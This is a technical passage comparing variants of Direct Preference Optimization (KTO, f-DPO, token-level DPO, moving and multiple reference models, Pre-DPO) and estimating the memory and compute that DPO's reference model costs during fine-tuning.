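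Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the Zephyr project's SFT model on UltraFeedback for one epoch. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad response. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
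| KTO with only one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5% | 43.2% |

Removing the reference point lowers the score by about four points. Replacing σ with log σ, so that the gradient no longer shrinks for badly wrong responses, eliminates most or all of the advantage over DPO. The shape of the loss therefore seems to matter more than the reference point.

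KTO doesn't always outperform DPO, and with Pythia models there was no significant difference between them. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an earlier study's results for Llama 3 8B, where KTO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO had 18.2%. The stronger argument for KTO is the data it can use. In one experiment with Llama 7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses, and KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set. Later work builds on KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual.

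### f-DPO: other measures of distance

The logarithm in the DPO loss comes from the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) works out how the loss changes when other f-divergences replace that penalty. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's responses, where u is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence used so far, called reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, which is the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

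Maximising the reward minus β times the divergence gives a reward of β f′(u) plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, where f′ is the slope of f. The prompt's amount cancels within a pair, as β log Z(x) did, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1. The ones cancel and the DPO loss returns.

The derivation requires f′ to be undefined at u = 0, which ensures that the best policy gives every response some probability. Otherwise, the constraint that probabilities can't be negative adds a term that differs between responses and doesn't cancel. Chi-squared divergence doesn't meet this condition, because its f′(u) = 2(u − 1) is defined at zero, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists later work that uses it as a stronger safeguard against over-optimisation. Adding a reverse KL term would meet the condition, because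 log u is undefined at zero.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with several divergences. Higher entropy means more varied responses.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Alignment accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u + 1 | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 61.7% | 12.90 |
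| Forward KL | −1/u | 54.3% | 13.01 |

None of the alternatives had higher accuracy than DPO, and those that increased variety lost some accuracy. The formulas suggest why. Suppose the chosen response's probability hasn't changed, the rejected response has a log-ratio of −5, and β is 0.1. In DPO the margin of implicit rewards is 0.5 and the pair still has a weight of 0.38. With forward KL, f′ is −1 for the chosen response and −148 for the rejected one, so the margin is 14.7. Even with the steeper slope of −1/u, the gradient on the rejected response is about 6,000 times smaller than in DPO. Training on that pair has practically stopped, which leaves the model closer to its varied starting point. The same β therefore holds the model to the reference with a different strength under each divergence, which may explain some of the differences in the table.

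f-DPO asks nothing new of the reference model. It needs one log-probability per response and puts the resulting ratio through a different function.

### Token-level DPO: a full distribution at every position

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that DPO moves the trained model away from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, adds a term that counteracts this. For a response y, let S(y) be the forward KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, summed over every position in the response. If m is DPO's margin of implicit rewards, the TDPO loss is

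L = −log σ(m − γβ[S(y_l) − S(y_w)])

where γ sets the strength of the added term. In the version that worked best, S(y_w) counts as a constant when the program computes the gradient. Training then lowers the divergence on the rejected response but doesn't raise it on the chosen one.

The term comes from applying the DPO derivation to each token. Every position then has its own Z, which depends on the preceding tokens. Those tokens differ between the two responses, so the Z terms don't cancel. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract from each token's value the average value of the tokens the reference model might have produced there. That removes Z and leaves β times the token's log-ratio plus β times the forward KL divergence at that position.

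Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and training has moved their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10% at every position. The forward KL divergence is then 0.51 per position, so a rejected response of ten tokens has S = 5.1. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, this S lowers the quantity inside σ by about 0.26.

DPO needs one log-probability per response from the reference model, while TDPO needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a response of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 20 million numbers. A forward pass computes them anyway, so TDPO needs no extra pass, but the program has to keep and compare them.

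The evidence that this helps is weak. With Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic data, Zeng and colleagues report an alignment accuracy of 67.3% for TDPO and 59.4% for DPO, and more varied responses from TDPO. But Wang and colleagues obtained 67.2% for DPO with the same model and dataset. The two papers' results for forward KL nearly agree, at 54.7% and 54.3%, so an unusually low DPO baseline may account for most of TDPO's lead in accuracy. *TGDPO* (2025), a paper on a different token-level method, compared TDPO with DPO on three chat benchmarks and found that they performed very similarly.

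### Moving the reference during training

A different baseline can leave the DPO loss as it is. Gorbatovski and colleagues keep the loss but let the reference model follow the trained model, a method they call TR-DPO (TR for trust region). A soft update mixes the weights of the two models after every training step:

π_ref ← α π_θ + (1 − α) π_ref

A hard update copies the trained model into the reference model every τ steps. The loss still uses one reference log-probability per response, but that value changes during training.

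One proposal is to copy the trained model into the reference model during training, which resets all the margins to zero and all the weights to 0.5. The DPO loss flattens as margins grow, and the proposal's proponents suspect that this makes it hard to recover when both responses in a pair have lost probability early on.

The soft update almost does this all the time. If each step moves the weights by about the same amount in the same direction, a reference model with α = 0.6 trails the trained model by two-thirds of a step, so log-ratios stay near zero. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO* that frequent updates give the pairs more nearly equal weights and weaken the reference model's restraining effect. The number of steps and the learning rate then probably affect how far the model moves from the SFT checkpoint more than β does.

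Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on 500 test prompts per task, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the shares of prompts on which TR-DPO won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Pythia model | Update | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.4% / 41.8% |
| 2.8B | Copy, τ = 512 | 39.8% / 36.8% | 47.4% / 42.0% |
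| 6.9B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 35.0% / 40.6% | 40.0% / 47.8% |
| 6.9B | Copy, τ = 512 | 39.6% / 37.4% | 49.4% / 41.0% |
| 12B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 40.0% / 36.0% | 43.8% / 45.0% |
| 12B | Copy, τ = 512 | 39.4% / 34.2% | 42.0% / 45.6% |

TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. With 500 prompts, a gap of less than about eight points could be chance, and most of the gaps were smaller than that. The researchers also picked α and τ from experiments with the 2.8B model, where the method looks most consistent. For the larger models, a fixed reference did about as well overall.

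The results for Llama 3 8B are more favourable. When training started from an SFT version of the base model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% for DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with copying every 32 steps. When it started from the Instruct model, the gain was smaller, from 40.3% for DPO to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with copying. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, copying did not improve the Instruct model's score (32.4%, against 32.6% for DPO). The DPO figures come from the earlier study, not from new runs, so small differences in training could account for some of the gap.

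Gorbatovski and colleagues also checked whether a lower β would have the same effect. They trained Pythia 2.8B with several values of β and had GPT-4 score the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same when the models were close to the SFT checkpoint. As the models moved further away, DPO's scores began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. Distance from the SFT model was therefore not harmful in itself, though the test used only 150 provocative prompts and an automatic judge.

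### Iterative DPO: a new reference for each round

In iterative DPO, developers run several complete rounds of training. In each round, the current model writes new responses and a judge turns them into preference pairs. The model trained in one round becomes the reference for the next. Kim and colleagues analysed a procedure that also collects new responses but keeps the original reference model.

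Changing the reference weakens the pull towards the starting point. If every round reached its optimum for the same reward r, the policy after T rounds would be proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(T × r(x,y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. Three rounds with β = 1 thus have the same solution as one round with β = 1/3. In the three-response example, the best response has a probability of 0.2 at the start, 0.53 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.93 after three. The reward stays the same here, but if it contains errors, their effect is multiplied too.

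In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data, with β = 0.1. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and swapped 10% of the labels at random to imitate noise. Iterative DPO did best after the second round and got worse in the third.

Their remedy builds each new reference by averaging the weights of all the models so far, including the SFT model. A small optimisation on the preference data determines each model's share of the average. When nothing else constrained the shares, a single model received nearly all of the average, and GPT-4.1-nano preferred the final model's responses to the SFT model's 63.0% of the time. Adding a penalty that encouraged a more even mix raised this to 68.4%, but too strong a penalty raised it only to 64.8%. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which was not in the training data,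 the corresponding win rates were 57.1%, 58.7% and 57.3%.

A reference that retains some of the earlier models therefore seems safer than the latest model alone. But Fu and Xue's main baselines did not include a run with new responses and the SFT model as a fixed reference, so it isn't clear how much of the third-round decline came from changing the reference and how much from training repeatedly on noisy labels.

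### Pre-DPO: training twice from the same start

Pan and colleagues use a reference model that has already learned from the preference data. They first train the SFT model with DPO, or with SimPO, a method that needs no reference model. Then they return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first run as a fixed reference.

As with the stronger references that Liu and colleagues tried, the pairs no longer start with equal weights. At the first step of the second run, the weight of a pair is

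σ(β × (first run's margin of log-probabilities − SFT model's margin))

With β = 0.05, a pair whose margin grew by 20 in the first run starts the second with a weight of 0.73, while one whose margin shrank by 5 starts with 0.44. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model was able to learn in the first. Pairs that are mislabelled or conflict with the rest tend to get less weight.

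The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Each Pre-DPO column uses the model from the column to its left as the reference.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base with SFT | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base with SFT | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
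| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The gain is 2.5 points on average. Pre-DPO trains twice, which takes twice as much compute, so Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two epochs. It reached 11.0% for the Llama base model and 35.2% for the Instruct model, both below Pre-DPO. A weaker pull towards the SFT model can't easily explain the gain either, because they had tuned β separately for each method. Pre-DPO usually worked best with a larger β than DPO did, and Liu and colleagues had found the same when they used a stronger outside model as the reference.

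The ordinary reference did as well in some tests. For the Qwen base model, DPO scored 33.1% on Arena-Hard and Pre-DPO with the DPO-trained reference scored 32.6%. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained a smaller Qwen model on each. On half A, Pre-DPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 11.6% to 13.9% with a reference trained on A, and to 12.9% with one trained on B. On half B, Pre-DPO scored 14.1% and 13.8% with the two references, about the same as DPO's 13.9%.

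### Several references at once

A developer might also want the trained model to stay near several models with different strengths. The natural objective subtracts β times a weighted average of the KL divergences from K reference models, with weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1. Because KL divergence is an average of log-probability differences, the K penalties combine into one. Apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt, the result is the penalty for a single reference with the log-probability

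w₁ log π₁(y|x) + … + w_K log π_K(y|x)

The prompt's amount cancels in the DPO loss, so this exact version needs only K log-probabilities per response and their weighted average.

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, did not use this solution. They optimised a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a different combined reference:

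π̃(y|x) = 1 / (w₁/π₁(y|x) + … + w_K/π_K(y|x))

The difference is large for whole responses. If two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −20 and −30, the exact version uses −25, while the formula above gives −29.3. The formula's result depends almost entirely on the model that gives the response the lowest probability.

Using reference models from different families makes training unstable, because their log-probabilities can differ by hundreds of units. Le and colleagues therefore limit how far the additional models' log-probabilities can be from those of the starting model. On a small, difficult dataset, Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B as a second reference reached 61% preference accuracy with a suitable limit and 45% without one, compared with 54% for DPO.

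With larger datasets, the second reference raised Llama's reward accuracy by three to five points, for example from 69.8% to 72.9% on UltraFeedback. Adding Llama as a reference when training Mistral raised reward accuracy by about one point or less. Tests of the models' abilities showed smaller gains. With three references, the average score on six benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than with DPO.

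*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) tested the idea with more references. Wu and Echarghaoui trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Le and colleagues had given more weight to models with a larger gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, whichever response the model favoured. Wu and Echarghaoui found that this favours confident models even when they are wrong. When they applied a similar rule to held-out data, most of the weight went to Phi-3 Medium, the largest reference, which often favoured the wrong response by a large gap.

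They tried four other ways to set the weights:

- the average size of each reference's gap on held-out pairs
- each reference's accuracy on held-out pairs
- the gaps on the previous batch
- a trial-and-error procedure that favours references whose use has recently improved accuracy

On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, all of these beat the original weighting, but ordinary DPO with a single reference did better still for six of the seven models, all except Phi-3. On UltraFeedback, the original weighting produced invalid gradients within five batches. Only one combination, a sum of separate DPO losses weighted by held-out accuracy, scored higher than the single references, and the error bars were too wide to be confident in its lead.

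Results differed little across the six models used as the single reference, one of which was the small Qwen model's own starting checkpoint. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the preference pairs supply most of what the model learns, and that the reference mainly keeps its language coherent. They compare the reference's role to ridge regression, a statistical method that keeps coefficients stable by pulling them towards zero, even though nobody expects the true values to be zero. However, they trained a very small model for only 100 to 200 steps without tuning β, and most of the references were about equally good at the task. A better reference had little chance to help under those conditions, so the result doesn't contradict the four-point gain that Liu and colleagues obtained for Mistral from a single stronger reference.

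## How much memory and compute the reference model costs

The claim that a reference model doubles the memory and processing time needed for training dates from 2024 or earlier. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss for translation models that needs no reference model. It says that DPO takes twice the memory of SFT, because the hardware has to hold both models, and twice the processing time, because both have to run. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on search systems, repeats the claim that dropping the reference model halves both.

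Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, also says that removing the reference model doubles the available GPU memory, but puts the saving for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 140 GB, the size of one 16-bit copy of the weights. That is usually less than half of the total, because training usually needs much more memory than the trained model's weights take up.

### Full fine-tuning

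*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley et al., 2019) lists what a GPU stores when it trains a model in mixed precision with Adam, the most common optimizer. In mixed precision, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), and the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). The table uses this list to work out the memory needed for two model sizes, and adds a frozen reference model.

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
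|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Running average of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB | 280 GB |
| **Total for the trained model** | **16** | **128 GB** | **1,120 GB** |
| Reference model, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 140 GB |

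The optimizer state (the three 32-bit rows) accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes. It includes a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates can accumulate. With a learning rate of one millionth, which is typical for DPO, Adam changes each weight by roughly a millionth per step. Near 0.01, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent values about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would wipe out nearly every update if the weights were stored only in that format.

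The reference model needs only its weights, so it adds 2 bytes per parameter to the trained model's 16, an increase of 12.5%. The 16-byte convention is still in use, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), which gives the same breakdown.

An extra 12.5% of memory can still make a run too large for a GPU. A model with 4.5 billion parameters needs 72 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. Adding a reference model brings the total to 81 GB, which doesn't fit on an 80 GB GPU.

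The increase rises to 25% if the reference model is in 32-bit format, which takes 4 bytes per parameter. This can happen by default if the developer loads the trained model in 32-bit format and the software copies it. For one of their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, Gopalan and colleagues list 29.9 GiB of 32-bit weights, 29.9 GiB of gradients and 59.8 GiB for Adam's two running averages. The total is 119.6 GiB (128 GB), which is again 16 bytes per parameter (4 + 4 + 8). They let Hugging Face's trainer make the frozen copy, and a copy in the same format takes another 29.9 GiB.

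Saving memory on the optimizer also increases the reference model's relative memory use. If a developer keeps everything in 16-bit format and accepts the rounding errors, the trained model needs 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit reference model still takes 2 bytes per parameter, which adds 25% to that figure.

### LoRA adapters

With a LoRA adapter, by contrast, a separate reference model nearly doubles the memory needed, because almost all the weights of the trained model are frozen as well. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model has an adapter with 40 million trainable parameters, or 0.5% of its size. The frozen weights take 16 GB. The adapter needs the full 16 bytes per parameter, but that is only 0.64 GB. A separate reference model adds another 16 GB, which raises the total from 16.6 GB to 32.6 GB, an increase of 96%.

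Xu, Sharaf and colleagues were in a similar situation, training 12 million parameters, about 0.1% of a 13-billion-parameter translation model. In 16-bit format, the frozen weights of such a model take 26 GB and the adapter with its optimizer state about 0.2 GB, so a second copy of the model would have increased the total by 99%. Their statement about memory was therefore nearly right for the stored weights in their experiments, provided that the program loads the reference model separately. Often it doesn't have to, because the frozen weights under the adapter can serve as the reference. The figure does not apply to full fine-tuning.

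Developers can shrink the frozen weights further by storing them in 4 bits per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model then takes 4 GB, plus 0.64 GB for the adapter. Adding a 4-bit reference model increases this total by 86%. Adding a 16-bit one more than quadruples it, from 4.6 GB to 20.6 GB, so a developer who compresses only the trained model loses most of the benefit.

### Training on several GPUs

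In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model being trained and processes different examples. If the program treats the reference model the same way, every GPU holds a copy of that too. In *Running DPOTrainer with custom gpu management*, a question on Hugging Face's forum, a user with four 80 GB GPUs counts eight models in memory and asks how to keep the reference model on just one GPU. The model has 0.5 billion parameters, so removing the reference copy from a GPU would free only about 1 GB in 16-bit format. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the four reference copies would take 64 GB in total.

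Plain data parallelism leaves the percentages unchanged, because each GPU holds a full copy of both models. ZeRO, introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, changes them by dividing the trained model's data among the GPUs. Its first stage divides the optimizer state, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the weights. With N GPUs, the first stage takes 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter on each GPU. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives 2 + 14/N for the second stage and 16/N for the third.

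The table shows what happens to an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs if each GPU also keeps a full 16-bit reference model.

| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Trained model, per GPU | With a full reference model on each GPU | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 GB | 144 GB | 12.5% |
| Optimizer state | 44 GB | 60 GB | 36% |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 30 GB | 46 GB | 53% |
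| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 16 GB | 32 GB | 100% |

So the reference model can double the memory even in full fine-tuning, if the developer divides everything except the reference model among the GPUs. The relative increase is larger with more GPUs. On 64 GPUs, the third stage leaves only 2 GB of the trained model on each, and a full copy of the reference model raises this ninefold, to 18 GB. Dividing the reference model in the same way brings the increase back to 12.5%, or 0.25 GB per GPU.

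Dividing the reference model among GPUs adds communication, because they have to collect each layer's weights from one another before using them. In the third stage of ZeRO, the GPUs exchange the trained model's weights twice per step, for the forward and backward passes, and its gradients once. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that this is 50% more traffic than in plain data parallelism. The reference model's forward pass requires collecting weights once more, which increases that traffic by about a third. With fast connections, some of this communication can happen during computation, so the effect on training time depends on the hardware.

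### Activations

The memory needed for weights, gradients and optimizer state doesn't depend on response length. Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, take more memory as the number of tokens grows. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that activations take about 60 GB for 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 24 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A 16-bit reference model of the same size takes 3 GB, so it would add less than 4% to the 84 GB total.

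The reference model's pass runs without gradients, so the program can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. The temporary memory this takes is small compared with what the trained model stores. If the reference model runs first, the program can free that memory before the trained model's activations build up, rather than needing it on top of them.

This advantage disappears if a method needs gradients from the reference model. AuxDPO, a modified loss from Gopalan and colleagues, has a penalty that depends on the gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities. On six of their eight GPUs, PyTorch reserved 25.9 GiB for DPO and 81.2 GiB for AuxDPO. Their paper doesn't break down the difference, but extra activations and gradients are a likely cause, because the memory allocated to lasting data was almost the same in both runs.

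Developers usually reduce activation memory with gradient checkpointing, which keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, this cuts activation memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB. The reference model's 3 GB is then a larger share again, adding 9% to a total of 32 GB. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* states that all of its trainers, including the one for DPO, use gradient checkpointing by default.

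*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that recomputing every block of the network removed nearly two-thirds of the activation memory and lowered peak memory by about a quarter, while training ran about a fifth slower. Activations must therefore have made up more than a third of peak memory without recomputation.

DPO uses more memory than SFT partly because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of one. With the same number of prompts per batch, DPO needs about twice the activation memory. Any loss that compares two responses needs this extra memory, with or without a reference model. A developer who switches from SFT to DPO may well mistakenly attribute the whole increase to the reference model.

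*TeleBoost* (2026), a report on training video-generation models, attributes the high peak memory of standard DPO to processing the preferred and rejected responses together. Both go through the same weights, and the software computes their gradients in a single backward pass. It can't release the intermediate gradients for one response until it has finished with the other, so peak memory grows with the total for both.

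TeleBoost splits the backward pass in two. The DPO gradient has one term for each response, and both terms share a factor, β times the pair's weight. Since this factor is just a number, the program can calculate it first, run the backward pass for the chosen response, free the memory, and then do the same for the rejected response. The two gradients add up to the original one. Peak memory then depends on the larger of the two responses, which halves this part of the memory when they are equally long.

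TeleBoost reports no extra computation in the backward pass. However, a program that avoids holding both responses' activations at once would have to repeat part of the forward pass, because the factor shared by the two responses' gradients depends on the trained model's log-probabilities for both.

### Logits

The largest single activation is often at the end of the network. At every position, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. DPO needs only the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, but a straightforward program first calculates and stores values for the whole vocabulary at every position.

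Take one preference pair with two responses of 1,024 tokens each, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3. In 32-bit format, the logits take

2 × 1,024 × 128,256 × 4 bytes = 1.05 GB

for each model. Prompt tokens and padding, the filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length, add to this unless the program leaves them out.

The trained model and the reference model produce equally large tables of logits, but the program only needs to keep two numbers per pair from the reference model's table, the log-probabilities of the two responses. It has to keep the trained model's whole table until the backward pass, which creates a gradient of the same size. The table and its gradient together take at least 2.1 GB per pair. With eight pairs on a GPU, they take 16.8 GB, slightly more than a 16-bit reference model with 8 billion parameters.

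In Hugging Face's SFT tests, skipping the positions that don't count towards the loss and processing the others in small groups typically reduced peak memory by about 30%, and by up to about 50% on one set-up with four GPUs. The tests used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens. Small models with large vocabularies benefit most, because logits take up a larger share of their memory.

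The best measurement for DPO comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using LoRA adapters and recomputation. Each of eight accelerators processed two pairs at a time, with at most 2,048 tokens per prompt and response, and the reference model ran during training. The table shows one profile of a training step.

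| Version | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at every position | 23,627 MB | 17.1 s |
| Logits only at response positions | 14,722 MB | 16.8 s |
| Logits at a random 60% of response positions | 14,080 MB | 16.8 s |

Leaving out the logits at unnecessary positions saved 8,905 MB, or 38%, and did not change the implicit rewards at all. That is more than the roughly 8 GB that a separate 16-bit reference model would take. Ignoring 40% of the response tokens as well saved only another 642 MB, and it does change the loss.

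The saving is plausible because it equals nearly two 32-bit tables of logits, each about 4.9 GB for four sequences at the maximum length. The measurement also shows that a live reference model doesn't require a second copy. Two 16-bit copies of a 4-billion-parameter model need 16 GB, more than the 14,722 MB peak, so no accelerator could have held both in full.

Speed and memory use also depend on how the program batches the responses. In another profile by Wu and colleagues, running the chosen and rejected responses together was 5% faster than running them separately but used 27% more memory (23,627 MB, compared with 18,571 MB). That percentage increase in memory is twice what a reference model causes in full fine-tuning.

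### Computation

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4N, half to compute the gradients for each layer's inputs, which are passed back to the previous layer, and half to compute the gradients for the weights. These estimates leave out the attention operations that grow with sequence length, so they are less accurate for very long sequences.

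In full fine-tuning, the trained model therefore takes 6N operations per token and the reference model takes 2N. Recomputing the activations repeats the trained model's forward pass, which adds 2N. This is a third of 6N, which matches the 33% overhead that Rajbhandari and colleagues give for recomputation.

LoRA freezes the weights under the adapter, so the program skips their gradients and the backward pass takes only a little more than 2N. Because training then takes less compute, the reference model accounts for a larger share of the total.

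| Set-up | Trained model, per token | Reference model, per token | Reference model's share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6N | 2N | 25% |
| Full fine-tuning with recomputation | 8N | 2N | 20% |
| LoRA | about 4N | 2N | about 33% |
| LoRA with recomputation | about 6N | 2N | about 25% |

The reference model doubles the number of forward passes, but it doesn't double the processing time in any of these cases. If it takes up 25% of a step's time, the step is a third longer than it would be without the reference model. If it takes up 20%, the step is a quarter longer.

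For mid-sized models, the reference model's compute is modest in absolute terms. An 8-billion-parameter reference model needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per epoch to process 64,000 pairs of 1,024-token responses, not counting the prompts. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about an hour and a half.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A layer may have 128 experts and use four per token, for example. Computation per token therefore depends on the active parameters, meaning those the token uses, but the memory must hold all of them. A reference model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes about as many operations per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model but ten times the memory, 200 GB instead of 20 GB.

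Such a model can also take longer than one would expect from the number of operations. In their early tests, Tao and colleagues found that adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed. Their software split the weights among the GPUs and gathered them again for every small batch, so the traffic grew with the total number of parameters. A reference model split this way would probably have the same problem.

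### Measured savings

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares DPO with its own reference-free loss by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. Training without a reference model took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO.

Both figures are close to the calculated ones for full fine-tuning. Counting operations with recomputation gives exactly 20%, and going from 18 bytes of memory per parameter to 16 saves 11%. The agreement on memory may be partly luck, because peak memory also includes activations, which reduce the reference model's share, and depends on how the GPUs divide the two models. Still, the saving is far less than half. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that DPO could match their method's memory use by running the reference model's passes separately from training, but that this wasn't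 standard practice.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure the reference model's share of the time, but another of their experiments gives an upper limit. For each pair, they ran the backward pass for only one of the two responses, chosen at random, and doubled its gradient to keep the average correct. The time per step fell by 29.9%, from 17.3 to 12.2 seconds, so the backward passes for both responses, including recomputation, must take about 60% of a full step. That leaves about 40% for the forward passes of both models and everything else, so the reference model can't account for much more than 20%.

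This is a little less than the 25% in the table for LoRA with recomputation, probably because the backward pass includes work that isn't included in the simple count. Skipping half of the backward passes therefore saved more time than removing the reference model could have. Over a whole run, training time fell from 188 to 128 minutes, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 58.3% to 58.1%. With a second random seed and with Mistral 7B, the time savings were similar and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

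Video models offer a rougher comparison. *Reg-DPO* (2025) moved the reference model and the frozen networks that compress images and video out of GPU memory whenever they weren't in use. This cut peak memory by about 10 GB on average, but moving the weights back and forth took about a minute per batch. The reference model must account for only part of the 10 GB.

Differences of this size are easy to misread because software reports memory in several ways. In the DPO run by Gopalan and colleagues, most of the GPUs had 16.3 GiB allocated to data, 25.9 GiB reserved by PyTorch and 29.4 GiB in use according to the hardware monitor. The first and last figures differ by 13 GiB, while a 32-bit reference model split equally across the GPUs would take less than 4 GiB on each. Rajbhandari and colleagues also saw training run out of memory with more than 30% still free, because the free space was in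 pieces too small to use. A comparison of methods therefore has to use the same measure throughout, and if a run with a reference model narrowly runs out of memory, better memory management may help more than a different loss.

### Which cost dominates

The table combines the figures for an 8-billion-parameter model and pairs of 1,024-token responses, with everything on one device. It includes the logits and their gradients but no other activations. Including those would lower all the percentages.

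| Set-up | Weights, gradients and optimizer state | Logits and their gradients | Separate 16-bit reference model | Increase from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 1 pair at a time | 128 GB | 2.1 GB | 16 GB | 12% |
| Full fine-tuning, 8 pairs at a time | 128 GB | 16.8 GB | 16 GB | 11% |
| LoRA, 1 pair at a time | 16.6 GB | 2.1 GB | 16 GB | 85% |
| LoRA, 8 pairs at a time | 16.6 GB | 16.8 GB | 16 GB | 48% |

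In full fine-tuning, the optimizer state takes the most memory at moderate batch sizes and lengths, so dividing it among GPUs saves more memory than removing the reference model. But if the trained model is already divided and every GPU still holds a full copy of the reference model, that copy can take the most memory, and dividing it too fixes most of the memory shortage.

With LoRA and small batches, a separate reference model nearly doubles memory use. As batches get larger or responses get longer, the memory used by logits and other activations approaches that used by the weights, and it becomes more useful to calculate fewer logits or process fewer pairs at once.

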